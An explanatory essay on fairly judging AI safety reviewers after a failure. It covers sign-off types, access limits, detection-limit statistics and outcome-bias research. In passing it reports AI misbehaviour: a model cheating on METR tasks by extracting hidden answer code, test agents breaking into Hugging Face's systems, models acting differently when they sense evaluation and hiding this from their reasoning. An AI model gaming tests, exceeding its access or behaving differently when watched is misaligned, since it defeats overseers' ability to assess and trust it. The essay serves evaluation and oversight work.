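# Judging AI safety reviewers after a failure: outcome bias, fair assessment and the effects of blame

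## What AI safety reviewers sign, and what their tests can show

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, and many also invite outsiders to test them. The testers look for dangerous abilities (such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a weapon), unintended behaviour, and ways around the safeguards. They report what they found, and the company decides whether to release the model. If it later does harm, people ask the testers why they let it through.

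It is reasonable to ask whether a tester should have caught a problem, but hard to answer, because the person asking knows the outcome and the tester did not. Doctors, auditors, social workers, dam engineers and earthquake scientists have faced the same question after disasters. AI testing adds further difficulties because the tests are often short, outsiders usually see little of the system, and some models can distinguish a test from real use.

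### Who tests, who advises and who decides

A *reviewer* is anyone who tests or assesses a system and reports on its safety, whether inside or outside the company that built it. Internal reviewers include red teams, whose job is to attack a model and provoke failures. External reviewers include METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable ("frontier") models, and Apollo Research, which concentrates on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. Governments also run institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and commercial firms do some of the work. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, lists the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator alongside METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio.

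Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially. METR goes further and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers give it model access and free usage.

After a failure, people tend to confuse three jobs: testing a system, advising on what the results mean, and deciding whether to release it. OpenAI sorts its outside help into independent evaluations, expert probing of a model, and reviews of the company's own methods. The first two are testing and the third is closer to advice, but OpenAI keeps the release decision in all three cases.

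The release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 shows the division between the outside reviewer, which supplied evidence, and the developer, which drew the conclusion. METR (2026) collected evidence on whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and stated that it was not checking compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic made that determination itself. Its *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the release, then cited outside testing as "consistent with this determination". After an accident, headlines would probably say that METR had "approved" Opus 5.5, which would be wrong.

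### Kinds of sign-off

A *sign-off* is a reviewer's recorded statement that lets a release or decision go ahead, subject to any limits it states. Sign-offs vary widely in strength.

The weakest statement reviewers sign amounts to "we found no failure in these tests". For example, Anthropic said it had "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak" in Opus 5.5 (a jailbreak is a trick for getting past a model's safeguards). This only reports the result of a search, so it would still be true if somebody found such a jailbreak the next day.

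Reviewers can make a somewhat stronger statement by estimating what the system cannot do. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged it likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR also acknowledged that the tasks were too few and too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Its judgement relied on the trend from earlier models and a little information from Anthropic.

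A statement about risk is stronger still, and it usually covers only particular dangers. METR called OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "low-risk incremental improvement" with respect to automated AI research and to a model copying itself and operating outside human control. Its statement did not cover biological weapons.

A reviewer can also assess a developer's whole safety argument. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that argued for a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. The review applied to particular versions of the document, and METR promised another if later changes affected its opinions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building outside assessment around this kind of review, with developers stating their safety claims and evaluators trying to verify or falsify them.

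The top-level claim is "the remaining risk is acceptable". It combines an estimate of the risk with a judgement about how much risk is worth bearing, and no test can supply that judgement. Developers normally decide whether the risk is acceptable. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic released the models with the higher rating.

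No settled scale exists for how much assurance a safety review provides, so for now one has to read the wording of each review. AVERI, an organisation that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has defined four "AI Assurance Levels", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But Krywko reported in September, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that there is no standard yet for what a rigorous audit involves.

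The wording can be quite candid. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated a lot, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
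|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR declined to call any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, basing this mainly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend in AI capabilities. METR noted that it had concentrated on what the model could do, and much less on whether the model's aims matched its developers' intentions.

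OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR described an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it reported changing no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". If GPT-5.6 Sol turned out to be far more capable than METR thought, a fair critic would have to challenge METR's inference from trends and benchmarks, because METR had already disavowed its measurement.

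### Time and access in 2026

Much of what reviewers can find depends on terms that others set. METR had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 and ran five tasks. It also had a ten-day window for Mythos 5.1, and its main evidence for that review came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues pointed out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators of two 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, got one week. They argued that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. Evaluators can run tools they already have in that time, but usually cannot design a new test, adapt an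 old one or re-run one that broke.

In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers reported having days where they once had weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage cap. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed these problems to access being voluntary: "you have to stay on their good side." This matters when judging reviewers, because someone who depends on a company's goodwill is badly placed to insist on more time.

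Depth of access matters as well as time. Most outside evaluators get "black-box" access: they send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. "White-box" access lets them examine the model's internal activity and retrain it. Charnock and colleagues doubted that one kind of access can replace another, because some faults, such as a hidden backdoor, are very hard to detect from the outside, no matter what documents the evaluator has.

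In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three audits, varying how far the auditor could see into the model, how many queries it could make, and how large a program it could train to analyse the answers. For measuring unfairness between two groups, more queries and computing power helped more than deeper access did. For catching a developer who swapped in a false answer, access was decisive. For detecting lies by language models, the first level of internal access produced most of the improvement. The simulations were small, and two used toy classifiers, but they suggest that whether a black-box review is adequate depends on what the reviewer was looking for.

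Access can be limited even after a serious incident. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Goyal and colleagues noted that the three investigators had seven pre-agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues stated that they had flagged every redaction that was important to their conclusions.

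Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Two errors distort judgements about reviewers after a failure, and psychologists have demonstrated both in experiments. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was, once it is known. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate the same decision, made on the same information, as worse because it turned out badly. A critic might show outcome bias without hindsight bias, accepting that nobody could have predicted a failure but still thinking less of the reviewer because it happened.

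In 1976 Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel published a pair of papers, both titled *Moral Luck*, on the related problem of holding people responsible for things beyond their control. Nagel's example is a driver who neglects to have his brakes checked. He is equally negligent whether or not a child runs into the road, but he is to blame for far more if the bad brakes contribute to a child's death. Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something a bystander does not, which Williams called agent-regret, and we would think it odd if the driver didn't feel it.

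Neither philosopher thought we could simply remove luck from moral life, and a reader might reasonably believe that outcomes affect how much someone should answer for. But that belief is about blame, and it doesn't justify revising our assessment of what the reviewer knew or how well the reviewer reasoned from it.

| | No harm follows | Harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | A careful review with stated limits, and the model behaves | The same review and the same sign-off, then a rare failure that the tests were unlikely to reveal |
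| **Bad decision** | The reviewer skips half the tests and gets away with it | The skipped tests would have exposed the fault |

Outcome bias leads people to judge a careful review as careless when it ended badly. It also leads them to judge careless reviews that ended well as careful, which probably does more damage over time because nobody investigates those reviews.

An outcome can still be evidence about the work behind it. Suppose one review in ten is careless, and harm follows 6% of careless reviews and 2% of careful ones. After a harmful failure, the chance that the review was careless rises from 10% to 25%. That increase is a good reason to examine the review, but there is still a 75% chance that the reviewer did the job properly.

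Reviewers can make two kinds of error. A *false approval* is passing something that proves harmful, and a *false alarm* is stopping or reporting something that would have been harmless. False approvals tend to become public, but false alarms usually go undetected, because no one sees how a blocked model would have behaved after release.

The *foresight standard* judges a decision only by what the reviewer knew, or could reasonably have found out, when making it, rather than by its results. What a reviewer could reasonably have found out depends on the information, methods, time, access and scope available to them. For example, METR (2026) published its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 in November but dated its observations to September 23, when it had limited access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate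 AI research. By November it had also completed a separate assessment using much more internal information. Under the foresight standard, it would be wrong to judge the September conclusion by that later evidence, even though METR had both.

However, a reviewer who knows that ten days are too few and signs without saying so has made an avoidable mistake in the sign-off, which poor access does not excuse.

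### Four ways to miss a failure

When a reviewer passes a system that later fails, the failure may have escaped for one of four reasons.

- **It was beyond any known method.** Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that models adjust their behaviour to who they think is asking, and that newer models no longer reveal this in their written reasoning. Its head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko: "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."
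- **It was below the detection limit.** The *detection limit* is the smallest failure rate that a given amount and kind of testing can be expected to reveal. The method was right and the failure was simply too rare to turn up.
- **It was outside the agreed scope.** Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator with a contract to test the finished model would have been looking in the wrong place, through no choice of its own.
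- **The reviewer did poor work.** A known method, within scope and with enough tests, would have exposed the problem, but the reviewer botched the test, ignored an odd result or claimed more than the evidence supported.

Only poor work is squarely the reviewer's fault. If the scope was too narrow or the budget too small, questions should go first to whoever set it, often the developer. If no method exists for detecting a danger, the people who decided to release anyway are responsible for that decision. In practice, responsibility is harder to assign, because reviewers sometimes help set their own scope, and a clever enough critic can nearly always describe a test that would have worked. It is useful to check whether anyone was running such a test, or calling for one, before the failure.

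### How much a clean test proves

The detection limit is the only part of this that can be calculated. Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of uses, and a reviewer runs *n* independent tests that resemble those uses. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result. For large *n*, this rate is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

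| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day that the bound allows, at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A reviewer who runs 10,000 tests without a failure still can't rule out a failure rate of 0.03%, which would mean 300 failures a day in a system used a million times a day. The true rate might be zero, but if it were above 0.03%, 10,000 tests without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty.

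The same calculation shows how often a good reviewer will miss a failure. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses, a reviewer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. If ten equally competent reviewers each ran that many tests, on average nine would report a clean result. At a million uses a day, the public would then encounter the failure about ten times daily, and those nine reviewers would have to explain why they had missed it.

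All of this assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, which is rarely true. Ten thousand prompts might consist of 100 scenarios, each worded 100 ways. If a model responds the same way to every wording of a scenario, the reviewer has closer to 100 tests, and the bound goes from 0.03% back up to 3%. If the grading software detects only half the failures, the bound doubles.

Coverage is probably the bigger problem. Charnock and colleagues observed that sampling alone cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs. If 1% of real use is unlike anything in the tests, 10,000 of a million daily uses fall outside the calculation. Some of those will come from people looking for failures, and an attacker who finds one prompt that works can send it repeatedly. The system also changes after release. AISI has described testing at intervals through a model's life, for example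 when a developer connects it to web search or other tools, because a sign-off on the earlier version may no longer apply.

Finally, a model may behave differently because it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators looked inside the model during automated behavioural audits, and in 43% of transcripts they found signs that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figures for three earlier models ranged from 32% to 36%. cheema complained that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The change may well be small, because the effects Transluce found were small on average. But Apollo Research warns that a model capable of deception could look benign under evaluation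 and act differently in use. With such a model, increasing the number of tests from ten thousand to ten million would make the calculated bound a thousand times smaller, but the reviewer would know hardly any more about what the model does for its users.

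## Experiments on judging a decision once its outcome is known

### What people think they would have predicted

An investigator who applies the foresight standard has to imagine not knowing about the failure. Since the 1970s, psychologists have been testing how well people can do this, and most of the results are discouraging.

Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, reports the classic experiments. He gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an obscure event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and listed four ways it might have ended. One group estimated the probability of each ending from the account alone. Four other groups read the same account with an extra sentence giving the ending. Each of these groups got a different ending, so three of the four read a false one.

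| Ending of the war | Average estimate, ending unknown | Average estimate among students who thought it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true ending) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four events. In all 24 comparisons, students who believed an ending had happened gave it a higher probability than students who didn't know the ending, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

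The students' views of the evidence changed too. One fact in the account was that the British officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. An investigator reading a tester's notes after an incident could easily do the same. The notes may contain dozens of odd results, and the one that resembles the failure will now look like a warning. Fischhoff quoted the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor and wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear".

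Fischhoff then tested whether people could undo the effect by trying. He asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending, and the average gap fell only from 10.8 points to 9.2. In another experiment, he had students guess the answers of other students who did not know the ending, and those who knew it themselves were still off by 8.7 points. Neither reduction was statistically significant. The second task is very close to what an investigator does when asking what a reasonable reviewer would have expected.

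Memory is unreliable in the same way. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their predictions. For events they believed had occurred, people remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had, and they remembered giving lower ones for events they believed had not. After an AI incident, a colleague may sincerely recall having had doubts all along, but a note written before the incident is much better evidence.

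The effect is less dependable than its fame suggests. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, with a correlation of 0.17, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, keeps an atlas of replications that lists one success and two failures for *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. The successful replication had 890 participants and an effect of *d* = 0.60. (Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.) The researchers who ran it also repeated a 1977 follow-up, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, with 608 people and got *d* = 0.40, according to FORRT.

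One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. The pooled effect across all its comparisons was only 0.12. The other, from 2024, has such a similar title that the two may overlap. Hindsight bias probably exists, but it is typically modest in these experiments. A shift of 10.8 points would make a 30% risk look like a risk of about 41%, which is far too small a change to make an unforeseeable failure look obvious.

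### Rating a decision when the odds are known

Fischhoff asked students to estimate probabilities but not to judge anyone's decision. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) wanted to know whether an outcome affects ratings of a decision even when the probabilities are not in dispute, so they gave people the probabilities.

In Baron and Hershey's best-known case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes chest pain and has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version, and the man dies in another. They also wrote versions in which the patient made the decision. Twenty students rated the thinking behind the decision from 3 ("clearly correct, and the opposite decision would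 be inexcusable") to −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable").

Twenty students is a very small sample, and each of them saw every version. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 adults recruited online, each of whom saw only one version. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

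| Who decided, and the result | Baron and Hershey | Aiyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Physician, success | 0.85 | 1.81 |
| Physician, failure | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Patient, success | 1.00 | 1.76 |
| Patient, failure | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The replication found a large effect, with *d* = 1.10 for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's. The effect was larger than in the original study, perhaps because people who saw only one version had no earlier answer to stay consistent with. Many of the 1988 students said they had remembered their rating of the matching case and repeated it.

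The bypass operation is a gamble with a known risk, but some of Baron and Hershey's other cases involve choosing a test, which is closer to what a safety reviewer does. In one, a physician had to pick between two tests for telling apart two equally likely diseases. Baron and Hershey set the accuracy figures so that the tests were equally good overall. When the chosen test pointed to the first disease, students rated the choice of test at −0.07 if the operation that followed succeeded and −1.30 if it failed. The failure showed that the test had given a wrong answer, but nobody could have known that when choosing it.

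In another case, a woman had a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician had agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance reached 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. Even a positive result would only have raised her chance of cancer to about 17% (0.04 ÷ 0.23), so the X-ray could not have changed the decision. On a scale from −30 to 30, students gave a physician who skipped the X-ray −1.0 if the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer. That gap almost disappeared when Baron and Hershey repeated the case with other students. In both experiments, though, students rated physicians much higher if they ran the useless X-ray. In the first, they gave such a physician 11.2 even when the X-ray had missed a cancer. AI reviewers who expect to be judged the same way have a reason to run tests that look thorough, whether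 or not the results could affect the release.

Baron and Hershey also found that people judge a decision by what would have happened otherwise. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. When he took the $200, students rated his choice at 15.1 when told the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when told it would have won. An AI safety reviewer who blocks a release usually isn't judged this way, which can help or hurt the reviewer.

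Their last experiment, on trust, used 111 students in Baron's own course on thinking and decision-making. They imagined another student choosing decks of cards on behalf of both of them, and each would get $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery" deck of unknown composition. In some versions the other student chose the mystery deck first and the ordinary deck second. Switching was a mistake if the first card was red, because that made the mystery deck more attractive, but it was sensible if the card was black. So the student who lost had decided better than the one who won. But 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let the winner decide for them, and only one became less willing. For the loser, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

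Most people who judge a decision by its outcome don't think they should. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their first participants whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet those seven had rated decisions significantly higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcome, but all four had favoured the decisions that turned out well.

Attention may explain part of the effect. A death on the operating table brings the risk of surgery to mind, which makes the argument against operating seem stronger than it did beforehand. Baron and Hershey found some support for this when physicians made the decision but none when patients did, so attention cannot fully explain the effect. Some participants apparently thought of luck as a personal quality, and one wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

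Aiyer and colleagues tested a different explanation, that people rate a decision lower after a failure because they hold the decision-maker more responsible. They predicted higher ratings of responsibility after a failure, but participants gave an average of 5.51 on a seven-point scale after a failure and 6.01 after a success. This is surprising because other experiments have found that people hold a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage is worse. Part of the reason may be that Aiyer and colleagues asked about responsibility for the decision to operate, which participants may have understood as a question about credit when the patient did well. Participants still rated the physician's decision lower after a death, even though they did not hold the physician more responsible for it.

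When the operation had succeeded, participants also thought that more people would have chosen it. In an unplanned analysis, Aiyer and colleagues estimated that this belief accounted for about 15% of the outcome effect. An investigator who asks what other competent reviewers would have done may therefore get an answer that depends on the outcome.

### Doctors judging other doctors

Evidence from medicine suggests that professionals judging work in their own field do no better than students and online volunteers, at least when the quality of the work is debatable.

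Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and the patient had suffered a temporary or permanent injury. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They divided the cases among 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the study's purpose and saw only one version of each case. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings of the care by 31 percentage points, while the opposite change raised it by 28 points.

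The anaesthetists also disagreed with each other. Cooper's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* summarised a talk by Frederick Cheney about related work in which pairs of reviewers independently read the same insurance claim. Agreement about the quality of care was fair to good overall, but only slight when the injury was temporary. Cheney thought this showed a basic flaw in the American legal system's reliance on individual expert witnesses.

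A more recent study shows which way the error runs. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, sent four emergency cases to 191 Dutch doctors. For each case, the doctors learned at random that the patient had done well, that the patient had done badly, or nothing at all. The cases came from an earlier American study and ranged from excellent care to poor care. These are the shares of doctors who considered the care adequate in three of them:

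| Case, and its intended quality of care | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Injury (below average) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the abdominal pain case, doctors who didn't know the outcome answered much like those who knew it was good, so the distortion came almost entirely from knowing about a bad outcome. In the chest pain case, it came from knowing about a good one. Most doctors recognized that the care was poor, but about a quarter of those told that the patient had recovered accepted it. With around 60 doctors in each group, these percentages are rough, but they fit the suspicion that people judge careless work less harshly when it turns out well.

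In the fourth case, a headache treated excellently, the outcome made no detectable difference. The bad result was rare, and doctors put its probability at 7% to 8% whatever they had been told about the outcome. A reviewer whose work is plainly excellent may therefore be fairly safe from outcome bias. Few AI safety reviewers can count on this, because their field does not yet have a settled standard of excellence.

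The doctors showed hindsight bias as well as outcome bias. Those who did not know how the abdominal pain case ended put the chance of a bad outcome at 14.9%, while those who knew it had ended badly put it at 32.4%. Years of clinical experience made no difference to how doctors rated the care.

A version of this problem arises in radiology when a patient turns out to have lung cancer and a doctor looks for the tumour on earlier chest X-rays. A Dutch study by Quekel and colleagues (1999), which Relias Media's *The Miss Rate of Lung Cancer in Chest Radiograph Interpretation* summarised, found that in about 19% of lung cancer patients the original reader had missed a tumour that was visible on the film in retrospect. The main reason was that other structures in the chest overlapped it.

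These misses were not all necessarily negligent, even though anyone can now see the tumour. The second reader knows that there is a tumour and roughly where it is, while the first reader was looking at an ordinary film from a patient who might have had nothing wrong. Much the same is true of transcripts of AI tests. Once an incident has revealed a particular behaviour, anyone can search old transcripts for it and will quite possibly find an example. That example alone does not show whether the original reviewer should have noticed it among thousands of others.

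Researchers have found outcome effects in other professions too, including in judgments of therapists whose patients became violent and in supervisors' ratings of auditors.

### Negligence in court

Jurors in a negligence case must decide whether a precaution was reasonable given the risk as it appeared beforehand, even though the case exists only because the harm occurred. This requires them to set aside a known outcome, which Fischhoff's students couldn't do.

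Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) tested whether knowing the outcome changes how people judge a decision. Some participants played officials deciding, before any flood, whether a city should pay for precautions to protect a riverside property. Others played jurors deciding, after a flood had damaged the property, whether the city had been negligent in not taking those precautions. Both groups received parallel evidence. About three quarters of the officials thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense, but most of the jurors found the city negligent for reaching that conclusion. The jurors also gave higher estimates of the flood's probability.

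This is a serious problem for anyone trying to obey the law. A city that did what a large majority of sensible people would have recommended would probably still lose the case. It could protect itself only by taking precautions that those same people would have considered a waste of money.

Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2023) reports ten preregistered experiments, with 2,043 people, on how outcomes affect judgments of blame. It found that a harmful outcome raised people's estimates of how probable the harm had been, and that these higher estimates led to harsher judgments of negligence and guilt. On this account, people who blame an unlucky person more are often trying to apply the foresight standard. They reasonably think that someone who ran a larger risk deserves more blame, but they overestimate the risk.

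Baron and Hershey told participants the probabilities and still found that the outcome affected how they rated the decision, which suggests that misjudging the risk in hindsight is not the only cause of the bias. After an AI failure, critics probably overestimate how likely the failure seemed beforehand, and then judge the reviewer's decision more harshly than even that inflated risk would justify.

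### Which remedies work

The cheapest remedy is to tell people to disregard the outcome, and it hardly works. Fischhoff's instruction took the gap from 10.8 points to 9.2. Believing that outcomes are irrelevant does not offer much protection either. Only 44 of the people Aiyer and colleagues recruited said that the outcome should not count, and those people still rated the successful decision higher, at 1.71 against 0.96. (With so few people, it is hard to tell whether their bias was any smaller than everyone else's.)

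Kamin and Rachlinski tried a stronger instruction, in which the judge warned some of the jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of all the other ways events could have turned out. It made no significant difference to the verdicts. A paragraph about hindsight at the front of an inquiry report would probably have little effect either.

Stating the prior probability has a better rationale, since a figure fixed in advance ought to stop people from inflating the risk later. But when Aiyer and colleagues gave all participants the 8% death rate and required them to answer a question about it correctly before continuing, the outcome effect was still large. Kneer and Skoczeń tested three strategies against hindsight bias and reported that some were very promising and others failed. An AI safety reviewer who writes a probability into a sign-off can at least show what they believed, even if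 critics later judge that belief harshly.

Showing people both outcomes may reduce outcome bias. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, where every student saw both versions of each case, 46% of the paired ratings were identical. Aiyer and colleagues, who showed each person only one version, found larger effects, though they warned against comparing such different designs. An investigator could imitate seeing both versions by asking how they would have judged the same file if nothing had gone wrong.

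Sezer, Zhang, Gino and Bazerman reported in 2016 that people showed less outcome bias when they were made to think about what the decision-maker intended before judging the result. Francesca Gino has faced allegations of data fabrication in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Overcoming The Outcome Bias*, a record of who collected the data for the paper, her three co-authors state that she collected none of it. The first two authors say that they ran all the studies and that only they had access to the data files. That removes the worry about Gino, but it is the authors' own statement and not a replication, so the finding is worth testing again before anyone builds a procedure on it.

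Blinding is the most convincing remedy because it hides the outcome from reviewers instead of asking them to ignore it. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, recommends that reviewers classify diagnostic mistakes without learning what happened to the patient, and that an independent panel assess the process of care in a structured way.

In the study by Plaum and colleagues, doctors who weren't told the outcome judged good care much more favourably than doctors who knew it had ended badly (84% against 44%). They also judged poor care more harshly than doctors who knew it had ended well (8% against 24%). Blinding reviewers to the outcome can therefore hurt the person under review as well as help them.

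Blinding reviewers to the outcome has limits. Almost a third of the blinded doctors considered the below-average care adequate and the rest did not, so one blind reviewer's verdict would depend heavily on who was chosen, and several independent reviewers are better. Blinding is also difficult after a famous failure, because someone who works in AI safety and receives a file about tests of a well-known model will often guess why.

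### When a bad outcome is evidence of bad work

Hershey and Baron, who had helped to establish outcome bias, raised a good objection to these findings. *Judgment by outcomes* (1992) asked when judging by results is justified, and argued that much research on the subject had failed to show that people who do so are biased at all.

Baron and Hershey argued in their 1988 paper that the person judging a decision often doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew, so the outcome can be a clue to the missing facts. A surgeon whose patient dies, for example, may have overlooked something that never reached the notes. Baron and Hershey thought it reasonable for someone who knows only the outcome to start by assuming that a disaster such as a space shuttle accident came from a bad decision. They added that outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators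 about what they knew.

Bayes' rule shows how much an outcome should count. Suppose that one reviewer in five is careless, and that incidents follow 5% of the approvals given by careful reviewers and 15% of those given by careless ones. (These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones for AI reviewers.) After one incident, the probability that the reviewer was careless is

(0.20 × 0.15) ÷ (0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.03 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 43%.

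When a failure is the only information available about a reviewer's work, it is relevant to judging the quality of that work, although it is still more likely that the reviewer was careful.

The calculation is simpler with odds. Before the incident, the odds that the reviewer is careless are 1 to 4. The incident is three times as likely after a careless approval, so the odds become 3 to 4. An investigator then obtains the reviewer's work file, which records the tests, the results and the reasoning behind the sign-off. If a file this good is ten times as likely to come from a careful reviewer as from a careless one, the odds fall to 3 to 40.

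| What the investigator knows | Odds of careless to careful | Probability of carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One incident | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| One incident, and a file ten times likelier from a careful reviewer | 3 to 40 | 7% |
| One incident, and a file only twice as likely from a careful reviewer | 3 to 8 | 27% |

In this example, the file matters much more than the incident, and an investigator who has read it should be less suspicious than before the incident happened. The last row covers a file that a careless reviewer could produce almost as easily as a careful one, perhaps because it consists of a standard template and some confident conclusions. A reviewer who kept no file, or whose client won't release it, stays at 43% or worse.

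How strongly the incident suggests carelessness also depends on the type of failure. If no known method could have detected it, careful and careless reviewers were equally likely to miss it, so the probability that this reviewer was careless stays at 20%. If any competent test would have revealed the failure, a careless reviewer might be 50 times as likely as a careful one to miss it, instead of 3 times, and the probability of carelessness would rise to 93%. An investigator therefore has to establish how detectable the failure was before drawing any conclusion from the fact that it occurred.

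A good outcome is weak evidence that a reviewer was careful. With the same invented rates, 95% of careful approvals and 85% of careless ones pass without incident. One approval without incident therefore lowers the probability of carelessness only from 20% to 18%. About ten in a row would lower it to 8%, if the approvals are independent and the reviewer's habits don't change. Companies that keep using a reviewer because nothing has gone wrong yet have little evidence that the reviewer is careful.

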